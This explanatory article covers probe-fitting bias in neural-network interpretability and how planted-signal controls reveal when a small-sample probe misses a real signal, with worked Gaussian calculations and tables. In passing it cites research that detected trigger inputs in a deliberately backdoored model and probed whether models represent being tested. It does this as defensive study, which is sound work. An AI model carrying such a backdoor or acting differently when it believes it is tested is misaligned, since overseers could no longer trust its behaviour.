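# Probe-fitting bias in interpretability experiments and planted-signal controls for detecting it

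## Probes, null results and controls

Probes are one of the most common tools in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher fits to predict a label from a network's activations. Accurate predictions show that the activations carry information about the label. A score near chance is ambiguous, because the network may not represent the property, or the probe may have been fitted on too few examples to detect even a clear signal. To test for the second possibility, researchers can use a planted-signal control, in which they add a signal of known size and check whether the same analysis finds it.

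### How a probe works

A language model turns each token of text (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers, and every layer of the network updates that list. The numbers at a given layer are its activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer ℓ is

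h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

Here h_0 is the initial encoding of the text. Attn_k is the output of layer k's attention module, which moves information between token positions, and MLP_k is the output of that layer's feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately. The stream at each position is a vector of d numbers, where d is often several thousand.

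*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a model's state just before it answers predicts how the response will be labelled. The study gave the model 100 prompts that set up a conflict of values, and a judging pipeline labelled 42 of the responses "derails" and the other 58 something else. For each prompt, the study recorded the residual stream, a vector of 8,192 numbers, at the last token before the response began. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, and a high total counts as a prediction of "derails".

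A probe with 8,192 weights can separate 100 examples perfectly even if the labels are meaningless, so a high score on the examples used for fitting is not evidence of a real signal. The study instead used five-fold cross-validation, fitting the probe on 80 examples, scoring it on the remaining 20, and rotating until every example had been scored once. A second cross-validation within each set of 80 chose how strongly to penalise large weights, so the scored examples did not affect that choice either.

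An even simpler probe is the mean-difference direction, which is the mean activation of the "yes" examples minus the mean activation of the "no" examples. A new activation's score is its projection onto that direction.

A common measure for such scores is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a mean-difference direction reached an AUROC above 0.99 for detecting inputs that triggered a hidden behaviour in a deliberately backdoored model. The prompts used to build the direction contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

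### False positives and misses

One of the two ways a probe can go wrong is a false positive, in which it scores well on a property that the network does not represent in any interesting sense. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on probing method, compares this to training a classifier on a camera's pictures, which nobody would take as evidence that the camera had learned to classify images.

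A miss occurs when the network represents the property but the probe scores near chance. Barez and colleagues' table of inappropriate uses of probing includes concluding from low probe accuracy that a property is "not encoded". They write that low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. A third possibility is that a linear direction for the property exists, but the researcher had too few examples to find it.

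Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, use an imagined auditor to illustrate how much a probe's score can vary with the test data. The auditor wants to certify that a language model does not encode gender stereotypes. On matched pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", her probe gets an AUROC of 1.0. The same probe on the same model gets 0.70 on a realistic corpus, where about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute. It gets 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even sparser markers, which looks like chance at that sample size. Hai and Li argue that such a result should be called "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets a similarly strict standard for claims about causal use inside a model, under which a negative result supports only "not established".

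### Control tasks and selectivity

Control tasks are a well-known guard against false positives in probing research. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, for parts of speech, with probes that assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. No network could have learned those tags in advance, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

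The results changed how people interpret probe accuracy. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron, a small neural network with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes had almost the same accuracy on the real tags, but the multilayer perceptron could have got most of its score by memorising.

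*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving only one tag to a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. It argues that the best model for such a task is therefore a pure memoriser, and that the task looks little like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on the control task. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, which conflicts with the paper's other evidence. Selectivity scores rest on the assumption that the representation contributes nothing to control accuracy, which can be wrong.

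Recent papers still use this idea, adapting the control to the structure that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed states along a model's written reasoning, where a state's position in the chain partly predicts its label. It therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another, so position alone does not explain their scores. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied mean-difference directions meant to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. Researchers build these directions from one set of prompts and score them on another, so memorisation is not the main concern. Noël found that directions carrying no information about testing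 still reproduced a substantial fraction of the published scores.

Shuffled-label controls cannot reveal when a probe has failed to find a signal that is present. Shuffling destroys the relation between activations and labels, so any probe, good or bad, should score at chance on shuffled labels. In the Parity task in *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502 against a baseline of 0.500, while real probes scored at least 0.9997, so the control was useful there. If the real probes had also scored 0.50, the control scores and the selectivity of zero would have been the same whether the networks did not track parity or the fitting routine was broken.

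Guarding against false positives can make misses more likely. One way Hewitt and Liang raised selectivity was to train on fewer sentences, 4,000 or 400 instead of 39,832. This worked well for parts of speech, but in the harder task of predicting which word each word grammatically depends on, it significantly lowered accuracy on the real labels too.

### What a null result can rule out

A null result is a test outcome that is not detectably different from what one would see if there were no effect. Judging this requires an estimate of how much scores vary by chance. A permutation null provides that estimate by repeatedly shuffling the labels, rerunning the analysis and recording the score. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reran its entire procedure this way 200 times per layer and required a real score to exceed the resulting distribution.

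*Excess Separability* (2026) compared a permutation null, which refits the probe, with a shortcut that resamples the scored items and keeps the fitted probe fixed. In simulations with no true effect, the false positive rate was between 2.0% and 2.5% for the permutation null and between 3.0% and 8.7% for the shortcut, which doesn't account for chance variation in fitting the probe.

There is also a formula for AUROC on a fresh test set. Hai and Li give its variance under no effect as (n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12·n₊·n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 42 positives and 58 negatives, the standard deviation is about 0.059, so a score of 0.59 would not be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Cross-validated scores need more care because the folds share training data. Hai and Li calibrate theirs on simulated nulls that repeat the full protocol.

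Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. The usual target is 0.8, and *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies it to comparisons between probes. One experiment added random noise of known variance to GloVe word vectors and measured how many test examples were needed to distinguish the noisy vectors from the originals by probe accuracy. For a power of 0.8, 1,024 examples were enough when the noise variance was 0.1, but up to 16,384 were needed when it was 0.03.

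The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a test would catch with a stated power, usually 80%. For the 42-to-58 test set above, it is an AUROC of roughly 0.65, if the scatter is about the same with an effect as without one. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of silent tool failures in AI agents rather than of probing, reports a control comparison over 114 pairs that measured a difference of exactly zero. The comparison's minimum detectable effect was 17 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 10 points.

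### Bias and variance

A null result can occur because the score is too uncertain or because it is too low on average, and these two problems need different fixes.

Variance is the uncertainty in a probe's measured score that comes from testing on a limited number of examples. Suppose a probe has found a direction with a true AUROC of 0.70, and the researcher tests it on ten positive and ten negative examples. By the formula above, chance scores have a standard deviation of 0.13, so a measured AUROC of 0.70 is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the chance level of 0.50. Testing on more examples reduces this uncertainty.

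Probe-fitting bias lowers a probe's expected score below what the best linear direction would achieve. Suppose that direction would score 0.80, but probes fitted on small samples differ from it enough that they average only 0.56. On 100 test examples, 0.56 is about one standard deviation above chance, a null result. Testing on 10,000 examples would narrow the error bar and make the result statistically significant, but the estimate would stay near 0.56. Raising the average toward 0.80 requires more training examples or a better fitting method. A power calculation based on the size of the test set does not account for this bias unless it also simulates the fitting.

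"Probe-fitting bias" is the amount by which a fitted probe systematically scores below what the activations would support. The name is a descriptive label, not an established technical term.

A low probe score is not always caused by probe-fitting bias. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers on a task where the best possible prediction can be computed exactly. On shifted data, the probe's R², the share of the target's variance that it predicts, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The data had become less informative, lowering the highest R² attainable from the input from 0.82 to 0.47. Without that ceiling, the drop could look like a degraded representation or a failing probe. Measured against the range between the ceiling and what simple inputs already predict, the probe did slightly better than before, recovering 82% instead of 78%. The ceiling is unknown in most real networks,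 which is why it helps to add a signal of known size.

### Positive controls and where to plant them

A positive control is a case in which the researcher already knows that the effect is present, run to check that the test can detect it. If the test fails there, its silence elsewhere means little. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) makes the point about physiological recordings, where a failed measurement and an absent effect "produce the same number". (Its controls passed, and a power calculation still showed the individual-level analysis to be uninformative, so a positive control does not replace that calculation.)

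In a planted-signal control, the researcher creates a positive case by adding a synthetic signal of known size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a single preprint, used this control before reading its main results and reporting an absence. Its instrument estimated an exponent for how steeply a model's loss rises along a given direction, which is 2 for an ordinary direction and 4 for an unusually flat one. To pass, the instrument had to return more than 3 for a planted flat direction and about 2 for a planted ordinary one. It returned 4.00 and 2.00.

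There are four places to plant a signal:

- In the activations. The researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations of the "yes" examples and reruns everything downstream. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) does something close to this inside a running model: it injects a task direction, averaged from worked examples, to check that the intervention behind its negative findings can transfer a state when there is one to transfer.
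- In the labels. The activations stay as they are, and the researcher generates labels that depend on them to a known degree, for instance by projecting onto a chosen direction, splitting at the midpoint and flipping a fixed share of the answers.
- In the fitting routine's input. Many analyses boil activations or weights down to summary features before fitting anything. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, adds a known signal to such features at graded strengths and reruns the pipeline. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, uses implanted signals to estimate the probability of detection at each strength.
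- In the model itself. The researcher trains a network to have the property. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asks whether models can report interventions on their own activations, and its positive case is a model fine-tuned to do so. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* also trains a two-layer transformer on addition and subtraction and checks whether the structure it is looking for has formed before testing for it.

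Where the signal is planted determines which steps get tested. Planting it in the summary features can't show whether the summary discarded the original signal. Training a property into the network tests every step from the network to the final score, but gives less precise control over the signal's size. A researcher can set the exact length of a vector added to the activations, but one who fine-tunes a model knows only that the behaviour is there and still has to measure how strong a trace it leaves.

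## A planted direction that a small-sample probe misses

If a property shifts a network's activations by a fixed vector, a linear direction for it exists, but a probe fitted on 50 examples of each class can still score close to chance. In a synthetic case with known noise, a short calculation gives the shortfall in accuracy. On real activations, where the noise is unknown, researchers can measure the shortfall by planting a known signal and testing how well a probe detects it.

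### Two overlapping clouds

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) calculates how precisely a researcher can estimate the direction between two classes of activations. It models each class as a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with mean μ₊ for the "yes" class and μ₋ for the "no" class. Within each class, every coordinate varies independently with the same standard deviation σ (isotropic noise). The true direction is r = μ₊ − μ₋, and the separation ρ is its length divided by σ.

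Let d be 4,096, the width of the residual stream in Llama-2-7B, and let ρ be 2. A probe that uses r itself as its direction projects each activation onto r, which gives two bell curves with centres two standard deviations apart. The best threshold is halfway between them, one standard deviation from each centre. Its accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%, which is the highest any probe can reach on this data. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

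A separation of 2 is deliberately weak. Varshney measured separations of 33 to 61 between harmful and harmless prompts in one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and a direction that strong is hard to miss. The calculation below matters for properties with weaker separation.

### The angle between the estimate and the truth

A real probe must estimate r from data. With n examples per class, each class mean has sampling variance σ²/n in every coordinate, so the difference between the two means has variance 2σ²/n. For n = 50, the standard deviation of that difference is only 0.2σ per coordinate.

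But the errors add up across 4,096 coordinates. The expected squared length of the whole error vector is 2dσ²/n, which makes it about 12.8σ long, compared with 2σ for the vector it obscures.

Almost all of that error is perpendicular to r, because r is one direction among thousands. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the estimate is therefore about ρ²σ² + 2dσ²/n. The component along r still averages ρσ. Dividing it by the length of the estimate gives the expected cosine between the mean-difference direction and the true one:

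cosine ≈ ρ / √(ρ² + 2d/n) = (1 + 2/κ)^(−1/2), with κ = nρ²/d.

With 50 examples per class, κ is 0.049 and the cosine is 0.154, an angle of about 81 degrees. The formula is approximate because it replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, but the resulting error is very small in thousands of dimensions. In Varshney's simulations of a closely related formula, for the similarity between two estimated directions, the largest error was 0.0015.

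A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with r. The fitted probe's cosine of 0.154 is about ten times larger, but still too small for the probe to classify well.

### From cosine to accuracy

Now project new activations onto the estimated direction. Isotropic noise has the same standard deviation, σ, along every direction, so the two bell curves keep their width. Their centres move closer together, from ρσ apart to ρσ times the cosine. A threshold at the midpoint gives

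accuracy ≈ Φ(ρ/2 × cosine).

The probe must also estimate the midpoint. With 50 examples per class, that estimate has a standard error of 0.1σ, and an error of this size lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

With a cosine of 0.154, the accuracy is Φ(0.154), or 56%. With 2,048 examples per class, κ is 2, the cosine is 0.707 and the accuracy is 76%. Reaching 80% takes about 5,000 examples per class, and approaching the 84% ceiling takes many thousands more.

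In *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, Fan and Fan (2008) derived an error bound for classifiers of tumour samples, where a study may have thousands of gene measurements but only tens of patients. With equal classes and isotropic noise of known variance, their bound reduces to the formula above. They call the problem noise accumulation and prove that it can reduce accuracy to chance even when an ideal rule would separate the classes perfectly. For instance, with ρ = 6, an ideal rule gets 99.9% accuracy, but a mean-difference probe with 50 examples per class in a million dimensions would get about 54%.

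Fan and Fan's remedy is to discard most of the features before fitting. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) describes a penalty of √p for using all p features, even if only a few of them carry signal. If the researcher in the synthetic case knew that r lay within ten particular coordinates, 50 examples per class would give 83% accuracy. But a network may not store a property in a few coordinates, and choosing them from the same small sample introduces further errors.

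### What the researcher would see

A study with 140 labelled examples might use 100 for fitting and 40 for testing. The standard error of a chance score on 40 examples is 7.9 percentage points, and the probe's expected accuracy is only 6 points above chance. To reject chance at the 5% level, the probe has to get at least 26 of the 40 right, which happens about one time in six.

Refitting the probe on fresh training data doesn't help much. The cosine varies by only about 0.015 between training samples, so the probe's true accuracy stays mostly between 55% and 57%. A researcher who repeated the fit on ten new samples could truthfully report that the weak result was stable.

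About 410 test examples would give 80% power to distinguish 56% accuracy from chance, but they would not remove the probe-fitting bias, which keeps accuracy below the 84% that a well-fitted direction would reach.

### Least squares at its worst

The mean-difference direction suits isotropic noise. Many probes instead use least squares, which chooses weights to minimise the squared error on the training labels. Without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), least squares can do much worse, and adding data can make it worse still.

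Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the error exactly in the limit where the number of features and the number of training examples both grow. Let γ be features divided by examples, τ² the variance of the noise in the labels and b² the strength of the signal. For isotropic features, the error in predicting the signal tends to

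- τ²·γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1, with more examples than features
- b²(1 − 1/γ) + τ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1, with more features than examples

Both expressions grow without bound as γ approaches 1. When the numbers of features and examples are about equal, essentially one set of weights fits the training labels perfectly, and those weights must be very large to fit all the noise in the labels. The noise averages out when there are far more examples than features. When features far outnumber examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest norm.

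In the synthetic case, the peak falls at 4,096 training examples (2,048 per class), where the mean-difference probe reaches 76% accuracy. Applying the same large-dimension approximation to the two Gaussian clouds gives the following accuracies.

| Examples per class | κ | Cosine of mean-difference direction | Mean-difference accuracy | Unregularised least-squares accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 56% | 56% |
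| 200 | 0.20 | 0.298 | 62% | 61% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.577 | 72% | 66% |
| 2,048 | 2 | 0.707 | 76% | close to 50% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.816 | 79% | 72% |
| 20,480 | 20 | 0.953 | 83% | 82% |

A researcher who doubled the data from 1,024 to 2,048 per class would watch a real signal disappear.

The choice of score also matters. Hastie and colleagues compare least squares with a null estimator that ignores the features. When signal and noise are equally strong, as in this example, least squares has lower squared error only if there are more than twice as many examples as features. With 1,024 examples per class, the fitted probe would therefore have a slightly negative R² while classifying 66% of new cases correctly, so a study that reported only R² would record a failure.

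On real activations, the peak in test error may not occur at n = d. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) analyses data with one group of high-variance features and one of low-variance features, and finds an additional peak where the number of examples equals the number of high-variance features. The error of a probe on a 4,096-dimensional residual stream could therefore also peak at a few hundred examples, if a few hundred directions hold most of the variance.

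### How regularisation helps and hurts

Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the squared length of the weight vector, to the average squared error. For isotropic features, Hastie and colleagues show that ridge with the best λ always beats the unregularised fit, and that cross-validation finds the best λ when the sample is large. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) cites an earlier theorem that extends part of this result to anisotropic features: with the best λ, the error curve is monotonic, so it has no peak. In the synthetic case, even a very heavy penalty is harmless because the ridge direction approaches the mean-difference direction as λ grows. At 2,048 examples per class, using the mean-difference direction raises accuracy from about 50% to 76%.

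Real activations are far from isotropic. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, reports that a single coordinate held 59% of the residual-stream variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the largest coordinate in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct held 1.4%. Ridge multiplies the least-squares weight along each principal direction of the data by s/(s + λ), where s is the variance in that direction (*Double Descent*, 2024). This factor is close to 1 when s is large and close to 0 when s is small, so when variances are this uneven, ridge shrinks the weights much more in some directions than in others.

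Suppose ten directions each have variance 100 and carry no information about the label. An eleventh has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class, and the class means are 0.4 apart along it, so the best threshold gets 98% accuracy. Least squares on 100 training examples gets about 97%. Ridge with λ = 1 multiplies the least-squares weights on the ten large directions by 0.99 and the weight on the eleventh by about 0.05. Chance correlations between the large directions and the label then dominate the score, and accuracy drops to about 55%.

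People accept this risk because a component's predictive power tends to increase with its variance, as *lassopack* (2019), a guide to regularised regression software, explains. *Double Descent* adds that estimates along low-variance components are unreliable. Principal component regression goes further than ridge and discards those components.

Whether the tendency holds has to be tested for each property and network. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the activations from one prompt into another and measured how much of the full effect each part transferred. The single highest-variance component of a set related to moral content transferred 1% of the effect on refusal and 5% of the effect on moral judgment. Sixteen components together transferred 27% and 66%. This is one result on 23 prompt pairs, without confidence intervals for the single component, and it concerns causal influence rather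 than decoding, but it is a reason not to assume that the highest-variance directions are the ones that matter.

Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance before fitting removes the worst of the problem. Reblitz-Richardson measured the effect with the participation ratio, (Σs)²/Σs², which estimates how many directions the variance is effectively spread over. Rescaling raised the ratio from 1.0 to 39 for Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 for Llama. Some unevenness remains because rescaling can't equalise directions that combine many correlated coordinates.

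### The planting procedure

The formulas above apply only when the noise distribution and ρ are known and the probe is simple. A real study meets none of these conditions. Its activations are uneven, its examples may be related, and its pipeline may choose layers and penalties. A planted-signal control replaces the formulas with a simulation on the study's own data.

1. Take the real activations and shuffle the labels. This keeps the real noise, outliers included, and breaks whatever relation the activations had to the property.
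2. Pick a direction v of length 1 and a dose a. Add a·v to every example whose shuffled label is "yes", in the training and test sets alike, before any centring, rescaling, dimension reduction or fitting.
3. Run the study's pipeline unchanged, including layer selection, tuning and the significance test, and record whether it reports a detection.
4. Repeat over a range of doses, including zero, with many directions and random seeds at each dose.
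5. Plot the share of runs that detect the signal against the dose.
6. Find the dose at which the curve crosses 80%. That is the minimum detectable effect.
7. If that dose is larger than the effects of interest, repair the pipeline and run the whole procedure again.

The curve for the synthetic case follows from the formulas. The table is for a mean-difference probe tested on 40 examples, which counts as detecting the direction if it gets at least 26 correct.

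| Dose (ρ) | Best possible accuracy | Detection rate, 50 per class | Detection rate, 2,048 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 69% | 6% | 26% |
| 2 | 84% | 17% | 97% |
| 3 | 93% | 48% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | almost 100% |

With 50 examples per class, the curve crosses 80% at a dose of about 3.7, where an ideal probe would be 97% accurate. A null result from this study therefore provides very little evidence about any property that a perfect linear probe could decode with, say, 90% accuracy. With 2,048 examples per class, the minimum detectable effect falls to about 1.6, where an ideal probe would be roughly 80% accurate. The dose is easier to judge as an ideal accuracy than as a vector length.

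Zero-dose runs check for false positives. If the pipeline detects a signal in much more than 5% of them, either information is leaking between the training and test data or the significance threshold is wrong, and the detection rates at higher doses are unreliable. Zero-dose runs are also a permutation null, so one batch can be used to set the threshold and another to check it.

Estimating a detection rate precisely requires enough runs. At a true rate of 80%, 20 runs give a standard error of 9 percentage points and 100 runs give 4. The spacing of the doses also matters. Truong used six doses from 0 to 4, and the measured curve dipped slightly at 0.25 before rising, so comparing a single dose with zero could have been misleading. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, larger planted signals also gave larger readings, which is stronger evidence than detection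 alone. *Excess Separability* measured a power curve for probes by planting effects under two simulators. It found power of 0.86 and 0.78 at a dose of 1.5 and warned that the method was underpowered below about 1.

#### Layer selection and the significance test

People are most tempted to shorten step 3. Suppose the real study probes 32 layers and reports the best accuracy. On 40 test examples, the highest of 32 independent chance scores averages about 66%. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers resemble one another, but the detection threshold still has to rise, which puts it even further above the expected accuracy of 56%. A control that tests only one preselected layer would therefore overstate the study's power.

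The researcher must also decide which layers receive the signal. Planting it in a single layer tests whether the selection step can find it, while planting it in every layer makes that step almost trivial. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector written at one layer tends to persist in later ones. Planting the signal from some layer onwards may therefore most closely imitate a real one.

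Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, set out what a valid permutation test requires here. The researcher keeps the same training and test splits for every shuffle and recomputes every training step that uses the labels. If k of the B shuffled scores are at least as high as the real score, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). The test assumes independent examples. For a simple probe whose direction depends linearly on the labels, the computation reduces to two matrix products per split, whatever the number of shuffles. A pipeline that selects layers or features has to be refitted for every shuffle. With five doses, 100 runs per dose and 200 shuffles per run, that means 100,000 refits, which is a good reason to use the zero-dose threshold instead.

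#### Repairing the pipeline

The right fix depends on where the signal was lost. Because the researcher knows v, they can compute the cosine between v and the fitted direction, which is a more sensitive measure than accuracy. If the cosine is low, the study needs more training examples, fewer dimensions or a different penalty. If the cosine is high but the detection rate is low, it needs more test examples or fewer layers to choose from. Tuning these choices on planted signals before returning to the real labels avoids adjusting the pipeline until the hoped-for result appears.

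Reblitz-Richardson recommends calculating the minimum detectable effect for each feasible sample size before starting a larger run, and describes a case in which this prevented a run that would not have helped. An intervention that added harmful content had produced erratic changes in refusal on Llama-3.1-8B. Saved results from the first run showed that repeating it with more prompts would not settle the comparison at any feasible sample size. The prompts already made the model refuse between 83% and 100% of the time, so the refusal rate had almost no room to rise. The solution was to reverse the intervention so that it removed harmful content.

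### Simulating labels from real features

A researcher can also plant the signal in the labels and leave the activations unchanged. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that searches DNA and RNA sequences for features that predict a biological outcome. The same check applies directly to network activations.

They take five real feature columns and simulate labels from a logistic model, in which a sum of the five with moderate weights sets the probability of a "yes". They then rerun the analysis that the system applies to real labels. It repeats feature selection on 100 half-samples and counts how often each feature is selected. It also tests each feature on sequences not used in fitting, with a correction for the number of candidates. The five planted features should top the ranking and pass the held-out test. A companion run with shuffled labels should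 find nothing. The system's automatic checkpoint rejects an analysis that fails either check.

Saveliev and colleagues note that features correlated with the planted five are also associated with the simulated labels, so finding them is not an error. They write that an empty result "is worth reporting when a planted effect of comparable size would have been found".

The equivalent for a probe is to project the activations onto a chosen direction, rescale the projection to unit variance and use it to set the probability of each label. The weight on the projection is the dose. If the projections are roughly Gaussian, no probe can exceed about 67% accuracy at a weight of 1, or about 78% at a weight of 2.

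Simulating labels leaves every activation as the network produced it, so the signal lies in variation that really occurs and keeps its natural correlations with everything else. Adding a vector can move activations to values the network never produces on its own. But simulated labels can only follow variation that the prompts already elicit. If no prompt elicits the property of interest, relabelling cannot create the shift in activations that the property would have caused, and adding a vector imitates that shift better.

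### Mistakes that void the control

The most serious mistake is planting the signal after the fit. If a researcher fits the direction first, or supplies v to the scoring step, and then adds the signal to the test examples, the control checks only the scoring. In the synthetic case, a probe that already has the right direction passes the 40-example test more than 99% of the time, but the actual pipeline passes only 17% of the time. The difference is the bias that the control was supposed to reveal. Planting after rescaling or dimension reduction is a milder version of the same mistake because it leaves those steps untested.

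A researcher also learns almost nothing from planting only an implausibly large dose. At ρ = 10, the probe with 50 examples per class gets 99.9% accuracy and passes every time. That would show that the code runs, but not that the probe can detect a signal at ρ = 2, which it usually misses. A sensible range of doses includes effects about as large as the one the researcher hoped to find, perhaps estimated from a related property with plentiful labels.

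Planting only along an easy direction is a harder mistake to spot. Suppose one direction in the synthetic case has ten times the standard deviation of the others, and the researcher sets the dose to two standard deviations of whichever direction receives it. Along the high-variance direction, the planted vector is 20σ long, which exceeds the 12.8σ of estimation error, and a probe trained on 50 examples per class reaches 84% accuracy. Along an ordinary direction, the same nominal dose gives 56%. If the dose were a fixed vector length instead, the high-variance direction would be the harder one, because its noise would obscure the signal. The researcher should therefore report the dose's units and plant along several kinds of direction, including low-variance directions and directions known to encode real properties.

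Where a control is measured can make it too easy in the same way. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether directions related to moral content lay within a common subspace of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. At the last control token before the response, the directions that should have passed scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 0.557 cutoff for the top 5% of random directions. Activations there varied in only about 15 effective dimensions, compared with 40 or more at the request tokens. A control run only at the request tokens would have passed, and a low score at the last control token would then have looked like evidence of absence.

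## How many labelled examples real probes need

The number of labelled examples a probe needs depends mostly on how far the property separates the two classes, which researchers usually don't know beforehand. On real activations, one team built a working probe from a single pair of examples, while another could not tell two probes apart with 65,536 examples.

### Choosing a dataset size from a pilot study

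In 2022, Zhu and colleagues proposed a way to calculate how much data a researcher needs to show that one probing setup beats another. The setups might apply the same probe to two language models, or two kinds of probe to one model. The procedure starts from a small pilot dataset:

1. Fit both probes on the pilot data and record the gap between their accuracies.
2. If the gap is tiny, around half a percentage point, repeat the pilot on other small samples. If the results stay almost indistinguishable, conclude that there is probably no difference to find.
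3. Otherwise, calculate how many training examples would bring each probe within half the gap of the best accuracy it could reach. Poor fitting could then no longer reverse their order.
4. Add validation and test sets, each a quarter of the size of the training set in these experiments.

Step 3 relies on a generalisation bound, a theorem that limits how far a classifier fitted on n examples can fall short of the best one of its kind. Rearranged to give n, it is

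n = 2·ln(2F/δ) / (gap/2)².

Here F is the number of different classifiers the probe could become, and δ, set to 10⁻⁸, is the probability that the guarantee fails.

Zhu and colleagues checked the recommendations by simulating power. They repeatedly drew subsets of the test examples and ran McNemar's test on each. The test uses only the examples that exactly one of the two probes classifies correctly. If only the first probe is right on a examples and only the second is right on b, the statistic is (a − b)²/(a + b), which is large when a and b differ by more than chance would explain. They estimated power as the share of subsets with a significant result.

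The table shows four of the comparisons. BERT is an early transformer language model, and the damaged version had extra training on scrambled text. The recommendations vary because each pilot size gave a different gap.

| Comparison | Task | Training examples that gave 80% power | Recommended training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and damaged BERT | Spotting swapped words | 1,024 | 17,331 to 49,647 |
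| BERT and GloVe | Verb tense | 16,384 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 |
| Logistic regression and multilayer perceptron | Sentence length | 12,288 | 40,001 to 148,437 |
| Logistic regression and multilayer perceptron | Spotting swapped words | Not reached at 65,536 | 801,472 to 7,757,460 |

In the first three rows, the recommendations were sufficient but 3 to 280 times larger than necessary. They also rest on a counting error. A probe with D + 1 weights of 32 bits each can take 2^(32(D+1)) forms, but the paper gives the number as 2³² × (D + 1). Correcting this for BERT's 768 activations multiplies the recommendations for logistic regression by about 350. The smallest recommendation in the table then becomes roughly 6 million labelled examples, so the bound is far too loose to be a practical guide.

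When Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with InferSent, an older sentence encoder, on sentence length, the average gap was 6.5 percentage points with 768 training examples and 19.6 points with 49,152. Random error tends to inflate an absolute gap in small samples, so it can't explain why the gap grew with more data. More likely, the probes fitted on little data had not yet captured much of what distinguishes the two models. A researcher who sees a tiny gap in a small pilot may therefore dismiss a real difference.

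### Learning curves across 113 tasks

A learning curve plots a probe's test score against the number of training examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) produced such curves for 113 yes-or-no tasks on activations from Gemma-2-9B, using 20 training set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. They tried five standard methods: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and multilayer perceptrons. For each task and size, they chose the method with the best validation score and tested it on an average of 1,945 held-out examples.

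They mainly wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help when data are scarce. An SAE is a network that re-expresses an activation vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They fitted probes on only the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, which is similar to Fan and Fan's remedy of discarding most features before fitting. Adding these probes to the available methods gave no meaningful average improvement at any training size, and the same was true on Llama-3.1-8B.

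Scarce data also made it hard to choose between methods. With two or three examples, the team had to compare settings by their scores on the training data. With 4 to 12, they held out two examples at a time. At the smallest sizes most methods had perfect validation scores, so the team used a tie-breaking rule to choose. A perfect validation score on so few examples is weak evidence of how well a method will perform on new ones.

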